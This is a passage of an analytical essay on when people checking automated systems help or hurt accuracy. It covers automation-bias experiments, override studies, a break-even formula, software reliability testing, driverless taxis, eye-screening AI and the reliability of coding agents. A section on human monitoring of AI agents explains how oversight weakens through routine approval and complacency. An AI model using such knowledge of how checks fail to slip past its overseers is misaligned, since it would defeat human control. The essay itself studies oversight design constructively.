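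In the same study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68, so the aid helped overall despite the errors it caused. But a machine that simply carried out the aid's instructions, with no way for students to override it, would have scored 88. The students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures (47%), but got about 5 of the other 88 events wrong even though the aid had told them what to do. Some of those 5 were probably missed button presses rather than deliberate overrides, but they lowered the score just the same. Having a person in charge therefore gained less than one event in 100.

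### Whether catch rates fall as machines improve

Reviews of many such experiments find a similar pattern. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings, summarises earlier work as showing that a person with a highly reliable aid does better than a person alone but worse than someone who depends on the aid entirely. People may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even though they would do better to ignore it. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combines results from 20 studies and estimates that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid.

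*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on what happens as machines take over more of a task. Routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped worse when the automation failed. These losses grew most clearly when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A designer who automates more of a task should therefore expect people to catch a smaller share of the machine's errors, even if its accuracy stays the same.

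We can't calculate the catch rate at 99.9% reliability from this evidence. In the 1992 experiment, reliability made no difference within the range tested. Studies of rare items and single failures suggest that catch rates are lower when errors are very rare, but those studies used different tasks. It would be unsafe to assume that a catch rate measured during a pilot project, when the machine still makes frequent mistakes, will hold after the machine improves.

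However, the whole system can improve even as the checker's catch rate falls. Suppose a machine's errors drop from 20 to 2 per 1,000 cases, while the checker's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Missed errors still fall from 8 to fewer than 2. False overrides are now the main danger. If the checker wrongly changes even 1% of correct outputs, she adds about 10 errors per 1,000 cases and repairs fewer than one.

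Laboratory tasks can make people look either worse or better at catching a machine's failures than they would be in real work. Students who take part for course credit have little reason to be careful, and a button that must be pressed within seconds gives them no time to think. But most of these machines failed much more often than a real system would, which should make their failures easier to catch. Professionals also trust false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators were available, but almost all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

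The results apply best to jobs in which a person watches a machine while doing something else by hand, such as flying, driving or running a plant. An official who opens one file at a time and must sign each decision has no competing manual task, although a heavy caseload may have a similar effect. Studies of actual overrides are more useful for this kind of work.

### Overrides in shops, hiring and courts

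Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override software that made stocking decisions from data. Allowing overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. This makes sense if the software learns from sales history, because a new product has little history and a merchant may know why customers have started to buy it. The retailer could allow overrides only for new products.

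In hiring, the bias from unseen outcomes is severe, since a company never finds out how well the people it rejected would have worked. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs at different times in different places. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer in jobs where turnover was a major cost. Managers could make exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, and those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

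Firms in the study sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired them later, and these people stayed longer than the yellow applicants who had been chosen ahead of them. This partly answers the objection that managers made exceptions because they had worse applicants. The comparison covers only passed-over applicants who were still available and eventually hired, but it is unusually direct evidence about the option that managers rejected. Managers also care about things other than how long people stay, so some exceptions may have been sensible for reasons that are not in the data.

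Bail is the hardest case to test because some outcomes are missing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed methods to deal with this by comparing judges who had been assigned similar cases. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most of these did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked more than other judges did, and to react less to striking events.

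A court could respond by letting only the best judges override. These judges are hard to identify, because a judge with few overrides may have a good record by luck, and the court can't observe what the defendants she detained would have done if released. The court would have to check that judges who did well in one period continued to do well in the next. Still, the finding shows that people can add something even to a good algorithm, and that a complete lockout would have prevented the best overrides as well as the worst.

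In all three studies, people had time to consider their decisions, and the average override did harm. The studies therefore provide evidence that intervention can be worse than inattention, which the monitoring experiments mostly do not. However, they measure success narrowly, by profit, length of employment or misconduct before trial, so an override made for another reason, such as a judge's concern for a defendant's children, counts as a mistake.

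### Combining people with AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23), which statisticians usually call small.

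The average matters less than how the results varied. Adding the AI tended to improve on people's performance when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept help with it. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, such as classifying images. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains, but there were far fewer of them, so this result is less certain.

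The relevant comparison for a lockout is between the human and machine together and the machine alone. The analysis suggests that a human check usually reduces accuracy when the machine is clearly better than the person. It covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before the current generation of AI systems. These systems outperform people at more tasks, which would make such losses more common if the pattern holds. But they can also explain their outputs at length and answer questions, which most of the older experiments did not test.

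### Learning or complacency among radiologists

Override rates change as people get used to a machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a large American hospital system who read more than 117,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In 2019 the hospitals began introducing software that flags scans in which it detects a clot. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

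The fall in the rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned how good the software was, or that they had stopped checking it properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both explanations and also suggest that hospitals and fear of liability may encourage radiologists to agree with the software. The rejection rate can't show which explanation is right because it counts both correct and mistaken rejections.

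Suppose that 10 of every 100 flags are false alarms. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 flags, 9 of them false alarms and 21 real clots. In the second year they reject 12. These might be 9 false alarms and 3 real clots if the radiologists have learned, or 3 false alarms and 9 real clots if they have become complacent. The rejection rate is 12% either way, but they catch 90% of the false alarms in the first case and 30% in the second. Even the complacent radiologists make fewer mistakes than in the first year, 16 instead of 22, because they reject fewer real clots.

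Later scans might have shown whether the radiologists or the software was right, but only 3.8% of patients scanned with the software had another scan within 30 days. These patients are unlikely to be typical, and a clot may dissolve or form between scans. Death rates hardly changed after the software was introduced, which is reassuring about the system as a whole. But radiologists rejected a positive finding in only 1.7% of all scans, so death rates are too crude a measure to show who was right.

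The most sceptical radiologists, those at the 95th percentile, rejected about 65% of positive findings at first, 30% in the second year and 50% by the fifth. The paper suggests that they may have come to defer too much, then returned to independent judgement. Over the same years, the median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. This may reflect complacency, but many radiologists read few of these scans. Someone who reads five a month sees only about six or seven positive findings a year, and could easily reject none while checking each one carefully.

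The hospitals could find out by having experts who do not know the software's findings re-read a sample of flagged scans from each year. If the radiologists were learning, their false override rate would fall while their catch rate held steady. If they were becoming complacent, both rates would fall.

The same ambiguity affects AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files and ask the user's permission for risky steps. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Users may have been clicking without reading, but careful users would also have approved 93% of the requests if that many were harmless. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced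 users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from routinely approving actions to watching for trouble, although people who keep using such a tool probably differ from beginners in other ways. Neither paper's figures show how many harmful actions users would have stopped.

### The broken leg

The oldest argument for letting people override a machine is that a person may have information the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula uses a professor's habits to predict that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula, however accurate it had been, because broken legs are too rare for it to have included them.

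Meehl did not think this justified overriding formulas freely. A broken leg is a fact that anyone can verify, and it almost settles the question. Most reasons for an override are weaker, such as a feeling that an applicant seems motivated. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their good departures do not make up for the bad ones. The studies of hiring and bail fit this description well. The best judges, and the merchants who dealt with new products, seem to have found real exceptions.

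People can also notice when the machine has gone wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Software gave them a risk score, but a technical fault sometimes made it display the wrong one. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. They had information from the call and the family's records that did not fit the displayed score.

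This was a natural version of a seeded-error test, and the human check at least partly passed it. Unlike in the simulator experiments, the workers had to understand each case anyway and could compare the score with their own impression. Checkers who form their own view seem more likely to catch errors than those who only watch the machine. A lockout would have been risky there because the software did not receive everything the workers knew.

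A designer can sometimes let people act on broken-leg cases, where they know a decisive fact that the machine doesn't, without allowing free overrides. The operator could correct an input, such as a wrong date of birth, and have the machine decide again, or could send the case to someone else for a stated reason that others can verify. This works only if the designer can anticipate roughly what kinds of fact will matter, so it will miss the rarest cases.

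### Remedies short of a lockout

If a check performs badly, an organisation may be able to improve it instead of removing it, most obviously by holding people responsible for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots of computerised aircraft, they found no significant difference in performance. A post hoc analysis did find that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case telling the others that they are accountable would change little.

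Studies generally find that training does little, but in an experiment on two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed. A wrong instruction gave trained people something to check. Training did not help them notice events that the machine failed to report, because they had no cue to look for them. A second crew member did not help with either kind of error, so an organisation should not assume that two checkers are better than one.

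Training also assumes that the problem is carelessness. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" can obscure several causes, and that changes to training or procedures do not address all of them. For instance, a radiologist may look less closely at a scan because the software has flagged nothing, which is reasonable if unflagged scans are usually clear. Telling her to be more vigilant would not give her the time to examine every scan as closely as she would without the software.

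Another approach is to give people the task back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved people's monitoring of the automation, whether the handover followed a fixed plan or depended on how well the person was doing. Like the handovers that Zerilli and colleagues recommend for maintaining skills, this method suits tasks that people do nearly as well as the machine.

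Planted errors can keep checkers alert as well as test how well they check, since staff who know that some errors are planted have a reason to look. These errors are less likely to harm the system's reliability or its operators' trust if the organisation tells staff about the programme, reveals each planted error straight after the decision, and prevents it from taking effect. Staff then have no reason to think the machine itself has got worse.

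The remaining risk is that people who expect planted errors will start to see errors in correct outputs and override them. An organisation that plants errors should therefore measure these false overrides over the same period. If the machine makes 2 errors in 1,000 cases and planting errors raises the catch rate from 20% to 80%, staff correct about one more error per 1,000 cases. If the false override rate also rises by 0.2 percentage points, they introduce about two new errors.

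## How reliable the machine must be, and how to show it

Whether a human check reduces errors depends on the checker as well as the machine. An organisation that has measured the checker's catch rate and false override rate can work out how reliable the machine must be before the check stops helping. Zerilli and colleagues instead ask for a machine that is near-perfect or better than human.

### The break-even point

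The formula that follows is the author's own arithmetic. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. A lockout leaves all the machine's errors in place, so the share of wrong results is e. A human check leaves the errors that the checker misses, e(1 − c), and adds the correct outputs that she spoils, (1 − e)f. The lockout therefore gives fewer errors when

e < e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

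which simplifies to

e / (1 − e) < f / c

The table shows how a checker affects 10,000 cases if she catches half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly changes one in 100 correct outputs (f = 0.01).

| Machine's error rate | Errors under a lockout | Errors with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 |
| 1% | 100 | 149 |
| 1.96% (break-even) | 196 | 196 |
| 5% | 500 | 345 |

Her false overrides only fall from 100 in the top row to 95 in the bottom row, because most outputs are correct in every row. But the number of errors for her to catch varies a great deal. If she were more careful and wrongly changed only one correct output in 1,000, the break-even point would fall from about 2% to 0.2%, and the machine with a 1% error rate would be better with her than without her.

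The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator added so little because the aid failed on 12% of events, just above the break-even point. Their catch rate of about 47% and false override rate of about 6% put that point near 11%.

Uncertain measurements make the break-even point uncertain too. Suppose a checker catches 25 of 50 errors planted by an organisation and wrongly changes 10 of 1,000 correct outputs. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, and her true false override rate from 0.5% to 1.8%. The break-even point could therefore be anywhere from below 1% to about 5%. The organisation can't tell whether her checking would help if the machine had a 2% error rate, but it can be fairly sure that it wouldn't help if the rate were 0.1%.

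The two kinds of error may also differ in cost. If an uncorrected machine error costs A and a false override costs B, the lockout does less harm when

e / (1 − e) < (f / c) × (B / A)

For the checker in the table, if a machine error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the break-even point falls from about 2% to 0.2%. If a false override does ten times as much harm as a machine error, it rises to about 17%. So an airline might reasonably want a pilot to question a machine that is almost never wrong, unless the pilot's likely response to a false suspicion is to shut down a working engine.

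### What complacency costs

If people never wrongly override the machine, f is zero and a lockout cannot improve accuracy on the part of the task it covers. The lockout can then be justified only by speed, the resources saved on checking, or the attention it frees for other work.

The last of these can be enough. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker catches half of its errors, her check prevents one error in every 200 cases. If the time she spends on d3 causes her to make more than one extra mistake per 200 cases in d0, d1 and d2, the organisation would do better to take d3 away from her. It could test this by measuring her work on d0, d1 and d2 with and without the check. This is a reason to relieve her of the duty to check, but not to stop her from intervening if she happens to notice something wrong.

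The formula also helps to test the claim that complacency stops mattering when a machine is nearly perfect. Complacency does harm when a checker misses errors she would have caught if she were attentive. Suppose an attentive checker catches 80% of errors. If the machine is wrong in 20% of cases, a complacent checker might still catch 75% of its errors, so complacency lets through one extra error per 100 cases. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, she might catch only 40%, which lets through two. If the machine is wrong in 0.1% of cases and she catches nothing, complacency lets through less than one extra error per 1,000 cases. These catch rates are invented, but the rate of extra errors can never exceed the machine's error rate, so it must shrink towards zero as the machine approaches perfection.

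So the claim is right about the average case but less reassuring about the total. A machine that makes one error per 100,000 decisions will make 100 errors in 10 million, and an attentive checker would have caught 80 of them. Whether those 80 matter depends on how each one affects people. There is also no particular error rate at which the danger disappears.

As the machine's error rate approaches zero, the number of errors that false overrides add approaches f, however good the checker is at catching mistakes. The accuracy argument for locking people out therefore depends on people wrongly overriding the machine rather than on their complacency.

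### Three standards that people confuse

"Reliable enough" can mean at least three things, and a machine may meet one of these standards while failing another.

A machine meets the human standard if it makes fewer errors than a person working without it. It meets the supervision standard if it makes fewer errors alone than with a person checking it, which the break-even formula tests. It meets the risk standard if the remaining harm is acceptable, given how many decisions it makes and how bad each error is.

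Suppose officials working alone get 10% of cases wrong, and software gets 5% wrong. The software easily meets the human standard. But if the checker in the table reviewed its work, the error rate would fall to 3.45%, so the software fails the supervision standard and a lockout would make results worse. The program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings also beat the human experts, but it got one prediction in four wrong. If an expert reviewed its predictions and corrected 60% of the errors, a lockout would improve accuracy only if the expert also changed more than 20% of the correct predictions to wrong ones.

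A machine can also meet the supervision standard and still be too dangerous to use. If software that controls an aircraft fails catastrophically once in 10,000 flights and pilots only make matters worse when they intervene, it is better to bar the pilots from intervening, but no airline should fly the aircraft. Conversely, a mail-sorting machine may have an acceptable error rate even though a clerk could reduce it further, and the post office may decide that the clerk costs too much.

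A lockout is the most accurate option only if the machine meets both the human and the supervision standards, because it must be more accurate than a person alone and than a person and the machine together. The risk standard then determines whether anyone should use it at all.

### How errors add up across a task

A designer who divides a task into small parts may end up automating several of them. If each of ten automated subroutines is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. For all ten to be right 99% of the time, each must be right about 99.9% of the time.

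The errors may well not be independent, since a badly scanned form could cause errors in all ten subroutines at once. The share of cases containing an error could range from 1%, if the errors always fell in the same cases, to 10%, if they never overlapped. When one wrong part spoils the result, assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case. When one machine checks another, it is close to assuming the best case, because errors that both machines share get through.

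The same arithmetic applies to a single subroutine that runs many times. A subroutine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses.

### How many trials it takes

A machine that has made no errors in testing may still have an error rate well above zero. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want this chance to be below 5% before they rule out an error rate as high as p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials if there are no errors, about 4,700 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two.

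The three standards can therefore require very different amounts of evidence. For the checker in the table, the break-even point is about 2%, so roughly 150 error-free cases would suggest that results are better without her. If the organisation requires an error rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million error-free cases.

The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The trials must be a fair sample of the cases the machine will handle, somebody must know the right answer to each, and the machine must stay the same throughout. Suppose a company tests its software on 3,000 cases, and each time it finds an error, it changes something and starts again with new cases. If the changes do nothing and the true error rate stays at 0.1%, the software has about a 5% chance of passing each test and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the company reports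 only the last test, its evidence is much weaker than it appears.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Some machines would need more trials than anyone could run. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument about systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Designers wanted the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight to be as low as one in a billion. A system that reliable would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

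Software usually improves during testing because programmers fix the faults they find. Butler and Finelli considered whether a trend in these improvements could replace longer tests. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before.

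Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Different programmers seem to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers can't prove independence for very reliable programs either, because observing shared failures would take just as long as measuring reliability directly. A designer who replaces a human check with a second program therefore can't simply multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both programs will fail.

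Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

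These limits are less restrictive for office work than for flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a month instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from more than a million years to 16 days. An agency that decides claims is closer to the once-a-month case, since it can run its software on years of old claims in an afternoon. Establishing the right answer to each claim is harder. Butler and Finelli noted that this step often takes longer than running the program.

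Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks they should do so where they can, because simply following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. Where they can't, they can try to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, say that such proofs are practical only if designers plan the system to suit them, and that an accurate analysis of reliability is practical only if it has to include few interacting parts. This favours small, simple subroutines. But a proof covers only what the specification covers. Software specified to rely on one sensor can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm if that sensor is faulty.

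### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes unusually detailed evidence on how its cars compare with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. The company's published differences imply that its cars had about 3 such crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 58.

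To make the comparison fairer, the company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look better. The company does the analysis itself, but it uses methods from peer-reviewed papers and lets others download the data.

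Whether a machine counts as better than human depends on which humans it is compared with. Waymo's taxis had similar rates of injury crashes in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate was 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The taxis' rate was therefore 71% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco, and the gap between those reductions is mainly due to the human drivers. Those drivers also include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has used an attentive, sober driver as a benchmark in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and sober.

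None of this tests the supervision standard, which would require the company to compare its driverless car with the same car supervised by a person ready to take over. The break-even formula gives some idea of how good that person would have to be. If she could prevent half of the remaining injury crashes, or about one every 3 million miles, her wrong interventions would have to cause fewer than that for her to make the car safer. She probably couldn't prevent half, because nearly half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and she could do little about another car hitting hers from behind. If she could prevent only a tenth, she would have to cause less than one injury crash every 15 million miles, while the average human driver has one about every 265,000 miles. A supervisor therefore seems likely to add little safety on these roads and might do harm, but this is an estimate,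 and nobody has measured her catch rate or her false override rate.

The crash rates also reflect help from people. In unusual situations, the car can request information from a remote worker to help it interpret its surroundings. This resembles referral, although the software keeps driving. A company that copied the software without the remote workers therefore could not rely on these rates.

Waymo says that a lower crash rate shows a benefit, but that a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence, has to establish that the system is safe enough to release. It also says that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. By the rule of three, even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that a fleet's rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall rate of road deaths in the United States.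 Simulations can add evidence. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can only include what its designers thought to put in it.

The evidence is weakest where conditions change. The results pool many versions of the software, because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the taxis' reliance on urban roads the company has already mapped. The five areas also get little or no snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing to drive without a human in Denver, which gets plenty of snow, and that it had begun testing its software in a new model of car with a specialist on board.

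The company could use a test period with a specialist in the car to measure what supervision contributes. It could record each intervention and simulate what the car would have done without it, to estimate both rates before the specialist leaves the car.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2018, does part of this work without an eye specialist. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software then outputs an instruction either to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

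Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, led the trial that supported its authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease, against a preset minimum of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a preset minimum of 82.5%.

These error rates are well short of near-perfect. Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 198 had the disease, so the software missed about 25 of them. About 4% of the people it cleared should have seen a specialist. That share depends on how common the disease is as well as on the software. If 10% of patients had the disease instead of 24%, and the software had the same error rates, about 1.5% of those it cleared would have it.

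A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit, but nobody examines the people it clears until the next screening. This is in effect a lockout for negative results, and it is safe only if the disease progresses slowly enough for the next annual test to catch missed cases. A trial of this size can't establish how often the software misses the most urgent cases. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, researchers would need to test it on about 300 such patients without a miss.

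The trial compared the software with an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. It didn't compare the software alone with the doctors who would otherwise examine these patients, or with the software plus a doctor checking each result. For many patients, though, the realistic alternative is no examination. In a randomised trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 young people with diabetes either had an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or were referred to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. At those rates, software that misses 13% of cases would find far more disease than referral to a specialist who misses none.

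Performance can vary widely outside a company's own trial. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven screening algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of the patients who needed referral. The researchers did not reveal which result belonged to which product, so a clinic could not use the study to choose one. But it could test a product on its own patients' images before relying on it to clear anyone.

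### General AI agents

An AI agent that writes software or does research has no fixed set of inputs, so its reliability is much harder to express as a single error rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people need to complete it, and fits a curve to the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

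A model's horizon can shrink sharply when the user demands more reliability. In November 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR has since revised its tasks, and newer models have much longer horizons, so these figures illustrate the drop but no longer show what agents can do.

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for a lockout on most work. At that rate, a person who caught half of the agent's failures would do net harm only if she also spoiled more than one in eight of its successes. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a time horizon of about seven seconds. That number isn't a reliable estimate, because it lies far outside the range that the tasks can measure, and a few badly written tasks could account for a 1% failure rate by themselves. A time horizon, however long, isn't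 designed to show the reliability that a lockout needs.

A designer also cannot work out an agent's success rate on a long task by multiplying its success rates on shorter ones. If failures were independent, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each of five 27-minute tasks would complete all five only 33% of the time. The fitted curve gives about 60% for a single 135-minute task. One likely reason is that an agent can notice and fix some of its own mistakes as it works.

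METR's measure also counts every failure equally, whether the agent reports that it could not finish or deletes the wrong files, though only the second does damage. To decide whether people can stop checking an agent, an organisation needs to know how often the agent causes damage when doing the organisation's own work. The organisation is more likely to get a usable answer for one narrow job, such as converting files from one format to another, where it can run thousands of trials and check every result automatically.

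## Choosing between a lockout, resistance and a warning

In most of the examples so far, a machine did the work and a person checked it. In cars and aircraft, a person often steers while a computer monitors her and intervenes when she seems to be making a mistake. The designer has to decide whether the computer should warn her, resist her or block her action. Resistance, such as a stiffer steering wheel, yields if she pushes harder, and engineers call it soft protection. Blocking is called hard protection and amounts to a lockout lasting a few seconds.

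*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a lockout, resistance and a warning, assuming that both the driver and the computer can be wrong. Toshiyuki Inagaki is a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer, co-wrote the ten-level scale of automation.

### Failing to act and acting wrongly

*Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) uses two examples. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does not. In the other, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up behind her in the next lane. The computer needs a different kind of authority in each case, because automatic braking does something the driver has failed to do, while blocking a lane change stops the driver from doing something she has chosen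 to do. Inagaki saw no serious concerns about letting a machine act when a person can't, but thought that letting it stop a person might be controversial.

Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that about 38% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. Automatic brakes would not have overridden any action by those drivers.

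The computer has to assess both the traffic and the driver, and it can be wrong about either. It can easily detect braking, because the car already registers the pedal, but it has to infer from less direct signs that the driver is about to change lanes. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a simulator study of truck driving in which drivers began to check the side mirror much more often about ten seconds before they moved over. But a driver may also check the mirror and decide to stay in the same lane.

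### How the model works

For the braking example, let d be the chance that the computer recognises a real danger, and n the chance that it recognises that the driver is not braking. Let r be the chance that she responds to a warning in time. If there is a danger and she is not braking, the chance of preventing an accident is

- with a warning: d × n × r
- with automatic braking: d × n

Automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning does, unless every driver responds to the warning, in which case they prevent equally many. The computer can also detect danger where there is none. If m is the chance of that mistake, a driver in safe traffic who is not braking gets a false alarm with probability m × n under either system. A false warning is annoying, but sudden braking on a clear road may cause the car behind to hit her.

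For the lane change, let a be the chance that the computer recognises that the driver is about to move over. Let h be the chance that she gives up after a warning, and y the chance that she gives up when the wheel stiffens. If the lane change is unsafe, the chance of preventing an accident is

- with a warning: a × d × h
- with soft protection: a × d × y
- with hard protection: a × d

If the lane change is safe, the computer wrongly opposes it with probability a × m under all three designs. The driver can ignore a mistaken warning or push through a stiff wheel, but under hard protection she cannot change lanes.

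These formulas assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently. Under them, hard protection always prevents at least as many accidents as the other designs, because the formulas for those designs multiply the same product by a number no greater than one. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines sometimes need the authority to act without a driver's consent. Their model supports this where drivers ignore warnings, but it doesn't penalise hard protection for blocking proper manoeuvres, so it can't show by itself which design is best.

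### A worked example

The following values are invented. Suppose the computer recognises 95% of intended lane changes (a = 0.95) and 95% of real dangers (d = 0.95), and mistakes 5% of safe situations for dangerous ones (m = 0.05). Drivers give up 70% of unsafe lane changes when the wheel stiffens (y = 0.7) and 50% after a warning (h = 0.5). One lane change in 100 is unsafe, and every unsafe one that goes ahead causes an accident.

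Of 10,000 attempted lane changes, 100 are unsafe and 9,900 are safe. Hard protection prevents about 90 accidents (100 × 0.95 × 0.95). The computer also opposes about 470 of the safe lane changes (9,900 × 0.95 × 0.05). The last column of the table assumes that drivers always recognise a mistaken intervention and overcome it without ill effect.

| Design | Accidents prevented | Proper lane changes opposed | Proper lane changes lost |
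|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 45 | 470 | 0 |
| Soft protection | 63 | 470 | 0 |
| Hard protection | 90 | 470 | 470 |

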